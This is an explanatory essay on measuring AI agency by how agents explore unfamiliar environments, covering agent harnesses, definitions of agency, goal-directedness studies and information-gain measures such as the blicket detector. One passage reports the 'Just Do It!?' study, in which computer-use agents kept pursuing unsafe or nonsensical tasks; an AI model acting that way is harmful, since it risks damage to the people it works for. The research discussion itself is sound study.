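# Measuring AI agency by how well a system gathers information in unfamiliar environments

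## What agency means and what it is to measure it by learning

In AI research, agency is the capacity to act on an environment in pursuit of goals. Many AI systems now have some agency. They edit files, run programs, search the web and make purchases, often for long stretches without human intervention. Researchers call these systems AI agents but disagree about how to measure their agency. Most tests score how well an agent does familiar kinds of tasks. Under a rival proposal, the better measure is how a system explores an unfamiliar environment and learns from what it finds there.

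The usual tests give agents ordinary work. In an example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an agent has to repair a login page that lets people in when they leave the password blank. The agent gets the code and a description of the fault, and automatic checks then test whether the repaired page rejects a blank password. The training data for a model of this sort includes thousands of login pages and thousands of similar repairs.

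The same agent now faces a machine with eight unlabelled buttons and a small screen. The agent has no instructions, and nobody has told it what the machine is for. Some buttons change the picture on the screen. Others seem to do nothing unless another button is pressed first. The agent can't make progress until it learns what the buttons do, and it can only learn that by pressing them.

Success at repairing the login page is evidence of competence, meaning how well a system performs a task, whether or not it had to learn anything to do so. The button machine is an unfamiliar environment, meaning one whose rules the system could not have known from training or instructions. In this case, it could not have known the goal either. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues draw a similar distinction in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, between settings that supply the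 information at the start and settings where an agent has to discover it. The distinction is a matter of degree and depends on how much of the work consists of finding things out. An agent repairing a login page still has to read the code to find the fault, and a machine with buttons has something in common with every video game in a model's training data.

### How a language model becomes an agent

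A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in software that runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software combines instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This cycle of observing, reasoning and acting repeats until the model responds with a message to the user. At the button machine, each tool request would be a press and each result the new picture on the screen.

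The harness is the software around the model. It passes observations to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model can remember. Anthropic uses "scaffold" for the same thing, though Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how such terms get mixed up in the field.

The harness affects learning most through memory. A model's context window limits how much text it can handle in one call, including both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. When the record grows too long, Codex compacts it, replacing the full history with a shorter list of items. An agent that pressed the third button forty steps ago may have the exact result in its context, a summary, or nothing, depending on the harness's design. As Anthropic puts it, anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the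 model working together.

### Learning from the prompt and learning by training

A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights, which affects everything the model does afterwards. In-context learning is learning within one task from the text and observations in the prompt, without changing the weights. For example, if the agent presses the second button and a dot moves left, the harness adds that observation to the prompt, and the model can then use the button to move the dot. If the prompt is cleared, the model loses this information because its weights have not changed.

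Sawyer and colleagues gave their models prompts but no further training, so the models could learn about the test environment only in context. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, contrast models whose behaviour is fixed once training ends with newer methods that keep training the agent while it works. They think fixed models are inadequate for new tasks in new environments.

Whether a system with fixed weights counts as adaptive can depend on how an observer describes it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, consider a rule that assigns one action to each possible input. An observer could call the rule adaptive because the action changes with the input, or fixed because the same input always gets the same action. Both descriptions fit a language model. Its weights don't change during the task, but its input includes everything that has happened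 so far, so it can behave very differently after forty presses than it did at the start. People who study in-context learning count that difference as learning.

### Exploration and exploitation

Exploration is acting to learn about the environment, and exploitation is using what one already knows to reach a goal. The two compete because an action taken to gather information often makes no direct progress toward the goal.

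Suppose that a green button on the machine pays one coin at every press, and that nobody has tried the red button beside it. There is a one in four chance that red pays three coins every time; otherwise it never pays anything. A single press of red pays three quarters of a coin on average, so an agent with one press left should press green. With ten presses left, pressing green every time pays ten coins. Trying red once and then staying with the better button pays 30 coins a quarter of the time and nine coins otherwise, an average of 14.25, so the agent should try red first. Red is worth trying because of what the agent learns from it, and the value of that knowledge grows with the number of presses left in which to use it. In a truly unfamiliar environment, the agent would also have to guess these odds, and perhaps even that the goal is to collect coins.

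Some researchers separate exploration from task completion. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) defines autonomous exploration as gathering information without a task in mind. The agent gets a set number of actions to probe its surroundings, then summarises what happened for later use. Its aim is to build a world model, an internal account of how the environment works that lets it predict what an action will do. However, as *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) points out, developers usually optimise agents to finish a task in as few interactions as possible. This gives an agent little reason to try actions that the task does not require.

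Exploring well also takes several skills, and a system that is good at choosing its next action could still be poor at the others. Sawyer and colleagues measure three skills separately: whether a model picks the actions it can expect to learn most from, whether it improves from one task to the next within a family of related tasks, and whether it notices that the rules have changed and learns the new ones.

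### The usual ways of grading agency

Definitions of an AI agent vary widely in how much they require. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven from computer science. The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would seem to include a thermostat. A stricter one requires a system to keep working towards goals over an extended period without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on their autonomy, their causal effect on the environment, the complexity of their goals and the range of their tasks. According to Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) in *Active Inference*, most definitions in practice rely on autonomy and goal-directedness.

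Autonomy usually means freedom from supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure it with a scale adapted from one for self-driving cars. At level 0, the system can act only as the person in charge dictates. At level 3, it does most tasks alone but needs human input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight. An agent that repairs login pages overnight without supervision would rank high on this scale, whether or not it learned anything.

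*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes an older definition from Russell and Norvig, who hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. By that standard, the night's repairs might show little autonomy. That depends largely on whether knowledge a model absorbed in training belongs to the designer or to the model, which Russell and Norvig do not settle in the passage.

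To grade goal-directedness, researchers commonly pick a goal and compare what the agent does with the best possible way of reaching it, a method that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls natural. The trouble is that a weak agent and a half-hearted one can get the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

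GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the agent's average performance, R₀ is what random choices would achieve, and R* is what the agent would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly wrong readings. Repeated measurements improve the estimate. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, full use of the agent's measuring skill would give 17, and its actual towers averaged 16, the score would be one half. The researchers estimate R* by testing the agent's measuring separately, as a task of its own. This comes close to grading exploration, but the agent knows from the start what to measure, how, and why.

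The third common measure is success on tasks, which for coding agents mostly means whether the program runs and passes its tests. A refinement is to grade agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, as the research organisation METR does in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, not to how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

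METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Long tasks can involve discovery. METR describes a typical one as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. But the score records only whether the agent finished, so an agent that had to work out the system would get the same score as one that already knew it.

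Some accounts treat learning as a distinct part of agency. Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Learning here means noticing that an outcome differs from what one expected and revising the expectation. The conditions for agency in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise include a model of what actions lead to and the ability to change course when that model changes.

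Each of these grades also depends on decisions by the tester. Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. With language models, where the system ends is a practical question. If a harness keeps a notebook of every button press, the tester must decide whether the notebook is part of the agent or outside help.

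### The rival proposal in two forms

In its strong form, the proposal is that agency is the capacity to acquire information in unfamiliar settings. On this view, a system that repairs ten thousand login pages using what it already knows shows skill but very little agency. Working out how the button machine behaves would show agency, even if the system then does nothing useful with the machine.

The weak form of the claim is that tests of exploration in unfamiliar settings reveal a part of agency that tests of competence miss. On this view, exploration should be measured separately, in addition to autonomy, goal-directedness and task length.

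Chai and Railton come close to the strong form when they write that "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry", but learning is only one of the seven capacities they list. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) is closer to the weak form. It criticizes the main methods of training and evaluating AI for giving too little weight to the conditions in which biological agency develops, including the constant need to act under uncertainty.

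The two forms need different kinds of support. The strong form is largely a claim about what agency is, so philosophical argument bears on it most directly, and no experiment could settle it alone. The weak form is a claim about measurement. It would be false if researchers could predict how well a system explores from its scores on familiar tasks, because separate tests of exploration would then add nothing.

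Formal measures help because they quantify how much information an action reveals, but they do not yet measure agency. Experiments on children, adults and animals can show how exploration works in creatures that most people already regard as agents, but not whether software that behaves the same way should also be called an agent.

In controlled experiments on language models, the experimenter knows the hidden rule and can often calculate the best next action. These experiments can also separate finding information from reasoning about it. In *Theory of Space* (2026), models explore an environment for themselves in one condition, and in another they receive the record of a scripted explorer that follows a standard strategy. A model that fails only when it has to explore for itself has a problem with gathering information. Such control requires a small, artificial world. The ARC Prize Foundation's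 *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) works on a larger scale, with a collection of new games that come with no instructions and no stated goal. Of these kinds of evidence, only observing agents at real work can show whether skill at exploring matters outside a test, but researchers can seldom know how much those agents had already learned in training.

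## Arguments for and against information seeking as a mark of agency

### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the original ARC puzzles, argued that developers can make a system skilled at any task they know about in advance, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or by adding training data. With enough recorded play, even a lookup table that matches each new screen to the nearest one on file could play a video game well. Chollet cited OpenAI Five, a program that played a cut-down version of the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of practice, but within days of its public release, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

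Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", rather than as skill itself. This measure takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much relevant experience it then received, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two people with the same background practise an unknown game for ten hours, the one who ends up playing better is by this definition the more intelligent, at least for games of that kind. Chollet did not present this as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it.

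Chollet's measure does not yet address agency. He assumes that a system aims to become skilled, and says he does not model why. His measure also does not depend on who chose the learner's experience. A curriculum, his term for the series of situations and feedback that a learner goes through, can come from a teacher or from the learner's own actions, and an equally informative curriculum counts the same either way. In his original puzzles, the test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. There is nothing to explore, so a system could do extremely well without acting to find something out.

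The point that developers can produce skill with training data also applies to agency. If agency includes coping with situations that nobody prepared the agent for, then an agent's success at repairing login pages is weak evidence of agency, because the developers may have trained it on that task. This supports the weak form of the proposal, which asks for separate tests of exploration, but not the strong form, which equates agency with acquiring information.

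### Belief, desire and a maze

Wilson and colleagues base their account of agency on the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that an agent's beliefs and desires cause its actions. For example, someone turns on the light because she wants to eat and believes that the fridge is in the kitchen. They derive three criteria for agency from this view. Intentionality means that a system's actions rest on its own beliefs and desires. Rationality means that the actions follow sensibly from its understanding of the world. Explainability means that an observer can trace the actions back to those beliefs and desires.

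Information seeking comes in through rationality rather than as a separate item on the list, since an agent that is unsure of something important often has good reason to check before it acts. Wilson and colleagues model this with active inference, a theory from neurobiology whose best-known proponent, Karl Friston, is a co-author. An active-inference agent has probabilities for how the world might be, which serve as beliefs, and probabilities that favour certain observations, which serve as desires. It picks the action with the lowest "expected free energy", which is lower when an action is likely to bring about preferred observations or to reduce uncertainty.

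Their demonstration is a small maze. One arm holds cheese and the other an electric shock, placed at random, and the agent stays in whichever arm it enters. It can also visit a cue, where an arrow points to the cheese. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it cannot work out that the cue will lead to cheese later, but it goes there anyway because its calculation gives weight to information for its own sake. Before it sees the cue, left and right are the same gamble, so its three actions give it only two distinguishable options. Afterwards, each action has a different known result. Wilson and colleagues measure this kind of control, which researchers call empowerment, and treat more of it as more agency. By this measure, an agent stuck in one of the arms has no empowerment.

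The maze shows that one calculation can combine curiosity and desire. It is weak evidence that exploring is a mark of agency, because the designers built the value of information into the agent. The maze was also hardly unfamiliar to the agent, since the experimenters set its beliefs by hand. It knew the layout and the rules, and only had to find out where the cheese was. The button machine would leave the agent far more to find out.

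Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment, the measure of control, also has a drawback. An agent that loves cheese will always go to the cue and then to the cheese, so it has no empowerment if the measure counts only what the agent would actually do given its preferences. They use a version that counts what the agent could do if it were free to choose anything, but this leaves out desire, which is half of what they mean by intentionality.

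The psychologist and philosopher Alison Gopnik has a broader doubt about Friston's idea that people act to minimise surprise. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked her about it in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025, she found it underspecified and suspected that the formalism might end up accounting for everything. The rationality criterion has a similar problem. Wilson and colleagues attribute an active-inference agent's strange behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in its model, and never to the way it decides, so such an agent cannot fail the criterion. Language models pose the opposite problem, because nobody can simply read off their beliefs and preferences to check whether their actions follow from them.

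### Language models as cultural technologies

Gopnik thinks language models are the wrong sort of thing to be agents. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, distinguish two ways of acquiring knowledge. Transmission passes on what other people have concluded, whether or not it is true. Truth-seeking works out the structure of the world from evidence and revises the answer when new evidence contradicts it. The same behaviour can come from either. For example, a pupil may answer an exam question correctly by understanding the material or only by remembering the lesson. Yiu and colleagues class language models with writing, print and libraries as technologies that make transmission more efficient.

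In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into something usable, such as a price. They contrast all of these with people and other animals, who perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. That list comes close to the strong form of the proposal, but it also includes goals. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine could not do these things, but they deny that making language models larger will produce one that does.

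They infer what the models can do from what the models are made of, but claims about what the models can do need separate evidence. Some of the early evidence is long out of date. Yiu and colleagues found that models did worse than young children at picking an everyday object to stand in for a missing tool, but those models were from 2023. In the 2025 interview, Gopnik said she would be impressed by AI systems "designing experiments" that reveal something new about the world. Cowen answered that they already do so in biology, that they prove theorems, and that they beat most economists on problems he has just made up. Gopnik replied that the Berkeley library also knows more than he does.

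Cowen's examples count against the library comparison, because a library cannot solve a problem that nobody has written about. Most of them are weaker evidence of inquiry. A made-up economics problem, for example, includes all the information needed to solve it. His biology example is the relevant one, but its strength as evidence depends on who chose the experiments and what the system did with the results. Observers could at least see whether a system met Gopnik's condition, so this part of the dispute can be tested by experiment.

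The view also fits a bare model better than a model in a harness. When an agent presses a button on the machine and the screen changes, the result comes from the machine, and no author put it in the training data. The agent may still ignore that result or explain it away, but a test of exploration would detect this.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi still call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and Gopnik (2026) maintains her position in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*. Farrell and Shalizi add a statistical reason for doubt. Training a model to do well on average trades worse results in rare situations for better results in common ones, and the model may give no sign that it is in a rare situation. If they are right, scores on familiar tasks will overstate a system's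 ability, which supports the weak form of the proposal.

### Playing badly and wanting to win

A beginner at Go may lose every game and still want to win as much as a champion does. If agency partly consists of pursuing goals, a test of agency that rewards success will wrongly penalize the beginner for lacking skill. This objection applies equally to tests of exploration, since one can try hard to explore and still do it badly.

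Everitt and colleagues answer it by comparing each model with its own abilities, using the score from the previous section. In March and April 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres tall. The measuring tool was typically off by about a tenth of a block's height. The models took a fair number of measurements when the whole task was to estimate one block's height, but every model took fewer when the estimate was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers.

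The models were therefore gathering less information than they had shown they could use. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer text of the larger tasks was not the cause. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across four kinds of task, and mostly held in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it fell, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. On a task of planning and stacking, they scored very high for goal-directedness without doing the task perfectly, like the determined beginner at Go.

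These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The method also assumes that models try harder at small tasks than at large ones, and it counts only the goal in the prompt. A model that had learned in training to keep its answers short might measure each block only once for that reason. It would then seem weakly committed to the tower task, even though it was firmly pursuing another goal.

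*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a test that requires no exploration. The researchers showed GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, the complete map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square, so that neither memory nor uncertainty could confuse the result. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. This behaviour is naturally described in terms of goals, including a mistaken one, but under the strong form of the proposal it could not count as evidence of agency, because the model had nothing to discover.

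Agents that operate a computer through its screen can also pursue a task without completing it. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested whether such agents continue with a task when it is unsafe or makes no sense. The small model Qwen2.5-7B showed an intention to continue in 84% of cases and completed the task in 21%, while LLaMA-3.2-11B did so in 89% and 18%. Gathering some information before acting would have helped these agents more than greater persistence.

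### Learners that want nothing, and agents with nothing to learn

A system might learn very well without wanting anything. For example, a program that finds a number between 1 and 1,000 by always guessing the middle of the remaining range needs at most ten guesses, and no strategy can guarantee fewer. Yet hardly anyone would call the program an agent. A defender of the strong form can reply that the setting is not unfamiliar, because a programmer supplied the range and the meaning of "higher" and "lower".

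A harder case is a device that works out every rule of the button machine and then sits still for ever. The defender can say that the device wanted to know the rules. That is a fair reply, since choosing one press over another for what it will reveal looks like pursuing an aim. But it brings a goal back into the definition, and curiosity becomes one goal among many. A system that only watches and forms accurate beliefs, without choosing where to look, lacks even that goal and does not act, though it may be very intelligent in Chollet's sense.

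An agent that already knows all it needs has no reason to seek information. If an arrow at the entrance to Wilson and colleagues' maze pointed to the cheese, the agent would skip the cue and go straight there. It would be strange to say that the arrow had made it less of an agent. The best reply is that exploration is a capacity, which an agent can have without using it, much as a driver on her daily commute can read a map but doesn't need to.

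This reply requires the tester to show that exploring would have been worthwhile before counting a failure to explore against an agent. Chollet notes that seeking novelty may speed up learning but may also be dangerous. An agent in a power station may be showing good sense when it leaves unlabelled buttons alone. But information that looks useless now may matter later. Chollet gives the example of a child who, by the age of ten, has learned only the simplest way to get as many sweets as possible and is badly prepared for the rest of life.

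### Exploring on instruction

An agent may explore only because its prompt tells it to. Wilson and colleagues hold that an action done on another's behalf is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to the other's beliefs and desires. By that standard, such exploration is not fully autonomous, and the curiosity behind it is the prompt writer's.

But a system told to explore must still decide how, just as a geologist sent to survey a valley must decide where to drill. In Everitt and colleagues' tasks, the prompt said that repeated measurements would help, and the models still took too few. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring skill allowed.

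A tester can check for initiative by running the same environment with and without the instruction to explore. An agent that explores well only when told to has the skill but lacks the initiative, though it would be harsh to conclude that it has no agency. Gopnik describes first-year university students who are excellent at taking tests but, when their teachers ask them to think up a new experiment, say that nobody ever taught them how.

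### Unfamiliar to whom

In practice, the most serious objection is that an environment's unfamiliarity depends on who encounters it. The button machine would puzzle a person who had never seen a screen much more than it would puzzle a teenager with a games console.

Chollet distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. Developers who know what is coming can prepare the system for it, so the system appears to adapt when the developers did the adapting beforehand. He therefore wants test tasks that neither has seen. It is hard to establish that a task meets this standard for language models, because the training text is so large that developers do not know everything in it. Designers can keep a new game secret until the day of the test, but it may still resemble older games.

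Chollet also gives a formal measure of how much of a task's solution a system already had at the start. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a model's knowledge of French would hardly matter at the button machine, but its familiarity with a thousand puzzle games would. He concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full is generally impractical, so he advises test designers to assume only what people seem to know from birth, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and basic number and geometry. He adds that systems with more extensive prior knowledge should not take such a test. If text absorbed in training counts as prior knowledge, that rule would exclude every large language model, and it would be a problem for most adults too, since they have also learned far more than they knew at birth.

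Prior knowledge can distort tests in new environments, but it distorts tests of familiar tasks even more, since there it can supply the entire answer. The problem is therefore not a reason to reject the proposal, though it does limit what a good score shows. A good score in a new environment is evidence of learning only to the extent that the tester can rule out recognition.

### Telling wanting, learning and doing apart

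In Everitt and colleagues' tower-building task, different failings can easily produce the same score. A low tower may mean that the agent had little drive to measure the blocks, that it could not turn noisy readings into a good estimate, or that it stacked the blocks badly. A test of agency has to distinguish between these causes. "Drive" here means only goal-directedness in their sense and implies nothing about feelings.

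A tester could give three copies of an agent the same goal on the button machine. The first copy also gets the full manual, the second gets a record of someone else's informative presses, and the third gets no help. Suppose the agent reaches the goal nine times in ten with the manual, eight times in ten with the record, and three times in ten alone. It can evidently operate the machine once it knows the rules, and it can learn the rules from good evidence, but it is bad at gathering that evidence itself.

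That could still be a lack of skill or a lack of drive. To find out which, the tester could make learning the rules the whole task. If the agent now presses the right buttons and works out the rules, it already had the skill but did not use it when the rules were only a means to something else. Everitt and colleagues found this pattern with their blocks. The tester could then change the goal and keep the rules the same. An agent that was pursuing the old goal, and that pursues the new one, should apply what it has learned without exploring again.

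Even then, an agent that stops exploring early might be pursuing some other aim from its training, such as finishing quickly, and its behaviour may not show whether it is. Researchers can look for evidence inside the model. In the grid experiment, they trained small programs called probes to read GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's upcoming moves. However, the prompt had described the goal square, and an aim that no prompt mentions would be much harder to find.

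## How information gathering is quantified

To judge how well an agent gathers information, a tester needs to know how much each available action could reveal. Researchers have proposed several measures of this, but the measures often rank different actions as best, and most require knowledge of the environment that a tester may not have.

### Entropy and information gain

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. Let F be the unknown rule of an environment, f any one rule that it could be, and p(f) the probability that a learner gives to that rule. The entropy is

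H(F) = −Σ p(f) log₂ p(f)

where the sum runs over the hypothesis space, meaning all the rules that the learner has not yet ruled out. The unit is the bit. When every rule is equally likely, entropy is simply the base-2 logarithm of their number, so eight rules give 3 bits and a single remaining rule gives 0.

Suppose the learner takes action x and sees outcome y. The information gain is the fall in entropy,

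IG(x, y) = H(F) − H(F | x, y)

where H(F | x, y) is the uncertainty that remains once the learner has taken the outcome into account. But the learner must choose x before it sees y. What it can calculate in advance is the expected information gain, an average over the possible outcomes:

EIG(x) = Σ p(y | x) IG(x, y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the learner gives to outcome y if it takes action x. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed expected information gain in 1956 as a way of choosing experiments (*Optimal experimental design*, 2024).

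A single observation can have a negative information gain, although the expected gain is never negative. For example, a learner that is 90% sure of one of two rules has 0.469 bits of uncertainty. If a surprising result leaves the two rules equally likely, the learner's uncertainty rises to 1 bit, even though it has learned something.

### The blicket detector

The blicket detector is a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects on it. Those objects are called "blickets", a made-up word. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the machine in 2000 to study how children learn about causes. Under a disjunctive (OR) rule, any one blicket lights the machine. Under a conjunctive (AND) rule, all the blickets must be on it together. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example of each. Either a burglar or the wind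 can set off an alarm, whereas a heart attack might take both high cholesterol and a genetic susceptibility.

Suppose a learner is shown three objects, A, B and C, and knows that exactly two are blickets, but not which two or whether the rule is OR or AND. Three possible pairs and two possible rules make six hypotheses. If they are equally likely, the learner starts with log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits of uncertainty.

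| Objects on the machine | Hypotheses under which it lights | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 of 6 | 0.918 bits |
| Two | 4 of 6 | 0.918 bits |
| All three | 6 of 6 | 0 bits |

If the learner tries A alone, the machine stays dark under every AND hypothesis, because one object is not enough. Under OR, it lights if A is a blicket, which is true of two of the three pairs. If it lights, two hypotheses remain, so uncertainty falls to 1 bit, a gain of 1.585 bits. If it stays dark, four remain, a gain of 0.585 bits. Weighting these gains by their probabilities, one third and two thirds, gives an expected gain of 0.918 bits.

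If A and B are on the machine together, it always lights under OR, since any two of the three objects include at least one blicket. Under AND, it lights only if A and B are the two blickets. The machine therefore lights under four of the six hypotheses, so this test also yields 0.918 bits of expected information.

A good plan starts by testing A alone. If the machine lights, the rule is OR and A is a blicket, and testing B alone shows whether the other blicket is B or C. If the machine stays dark, the learner tests A and B together, which splits the remaining four hypotheses in half, and one more test identifies the correct one. The plan takes two tests a third of the time and three otherwise, and no plan has a lower average.

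A learner that tests only single objects can never identify the pair under AND. After A and B have each failed alone, it can conclude that the rule is AND, because under OR at least one of them would have worked. But all three pairs are still possible, and more single-object tests cannot distinguish them, so the learner's uncertainty stays at 1.585 bits.

Putting all three objects on the machine lights it under every hypothesis, so the result rules nothing out. If a tester counted only how often the light came on, a learner who did this every time would get a perfect score.

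GX-Chen and colleagues turned the detector into a text game for language models, with four or eight objects and an unstated number of blickets. They count 2^(N+1) hypotheses for N objects, so eight objects give 512 hypotheses, or 9 bits. For comparison, they wrote a program that calculates the expected information gain of each possible next move and picks the highest. It looks only one move ahead, so they describe it as a good approximation of the best possible explorer. Such a program would do badly in some environments because it would skip a move that reveals nothing itself but makes an informative test possible later.

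### Dependence on prior beliefs

The expected information gain of a test depends on what the learner already believes. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) illustrates this with two medical-style tests whose merits change with how common the condition is. Similarly, suppose a learner in a blicket experiment is 90% sure that the rule is OR but has no idea which two objects are blickets. Testing one object has an expected gain of 0.971 bits, while testing a pair has an expected gain of only 0.353 bits, because the learner is already nearly certain that the pair will light the machine. The learner will therefore sensibly begin with single objects, but will take longer to discover that the rule is AND if that is the case.

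The tester therefore has to decide whose beliefs to use in scoring. GX-Chen and colleagues score every model as though it had started with even odds. An agent that starts with a strong leaning towards OR rules may then look like a poor explorer even when its choices follow reasonably from its beliefs. The researchers suspect that this kind of bias caused their models' trouble with AND rules. It would need a different remedy from careless test selection.

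### What information is worth

Bits measure how much a learner finds out, but not whether it matters. In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard defined the value of information as what a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved before choosing. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, builds on this definition. For a single decision, it is

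VOI = Σ p(y) max E[R | a, y] − max E[R | a]

where y is what the decision maker might find out, a is a choice open to it, R is the payoff, E is an average, and "max" means picking the choice with the highest average payoff.

In the earlier example, the green button always pays one coin, and the red one has a one in four chance of always paying three and otherwise always pays nothing. Learning which kind of button red is brings 0.811 bits in each of the following cases, but the value of that knowledge varies. With one press left, it raises the average payoff from 1 coin to 1.5, so it is worth half a coin. With ten presses left, it raises the average payoff from 10 coins to 15, so it is worth five. If red could never pay more than half a coin, the knowledge would be worth nothing, because the agent would press green anyway.

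An agent usually has to use some of its actions to get information. Wei therefore compares a planner that expects to learn from future observations with one that plans as if it will learn nothing. With ten presses, the first planner tries red first and averages 14.25 coins, while the second always presses green and averages 10, so the ability to plan for learning is worth 4.25 coins.

The tester has to know the payoffs to calculate any of this. When nobody has stated the goal, the agent can't know them, and sometimes the tester can't either. Expected information gain, measured in bits, avoids this problem by assuming that the learner's only goal is to be right about the rule. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains that the value of an experiment is exactly its expected information gain if the learner's only task is to state probabilities for the hypotheses and its score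 is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one.

Expected free energy, the quantity that guided the agent to the cue in Wilson and colleagues' maze, adds the two kinds of value together. In its most common form it is

EFE(a) = −E[log P̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a))]

where a is a course of action, o is what the agent will observe and s is the hidden state of the world. P̃(o) is high for observations that the agent prefers. Q stands for the agent's beliefs, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far an observation would move them. The first average is the pragmatic value of the action. The second is its epistemic value, which is the expected information gain about the hidden state.

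Wei shows that, under certain assumptions, the epistemic term partly makes up for planning that ignores future learning. It can also distract the agent. Suppose one bit counts as much as one coin and only one press is left. Red is then worth 0.75 coins plus 0.811 bits, or 1.56, against 1 for green. The agent presses red, gets fewer coins on average, and can never use what it learned. Wei's solution is to make the preferences strong enough to outweigh the epistemic term. A tester who graded agents on information gain alone would count this wasted press as good exploration.

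The epistemic term can also be computed incorrectly. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) works through a case in which an influential version of the formula gives a strongly negative epistemic value, so that maximising it does not promote exploration. Expected information gain cannot be negative, so the formula was not measuring it in that case.

### Visit counts, surprise and the noise problem

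Because no list of hypotheses exists for a typical video game, researchers who train agents on games have used simpler signals to produce intrinsic motivation, a drive to explore that does not depend on the task's reward.

The simplest measure is a visit count. The program counts how often the agent has been in each state and rewards it for reaching states with low counts. This requires only a way to tell states apart, not hypotheses or a model of outcomes. But it treats all new states as equally informative. The three objects in the blicket example allow eight arrangements, including the empty machine. A visit count rewards trying the empty and the full machine as much as the other six, although the learner can't learn anything from either. In the eight-object game of GX-Chen and colleagues, the number of different arrangements a model tried had a rank correlation of 0.33 with its success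 in identifying the blickets, compared with 0.76 for information gain.

A second signal is prediction error. The agent trains a world model as it goes, and its reward is the amount by which the model mispredicts the next observation:

r = ‖f(x, a) − x′‖²

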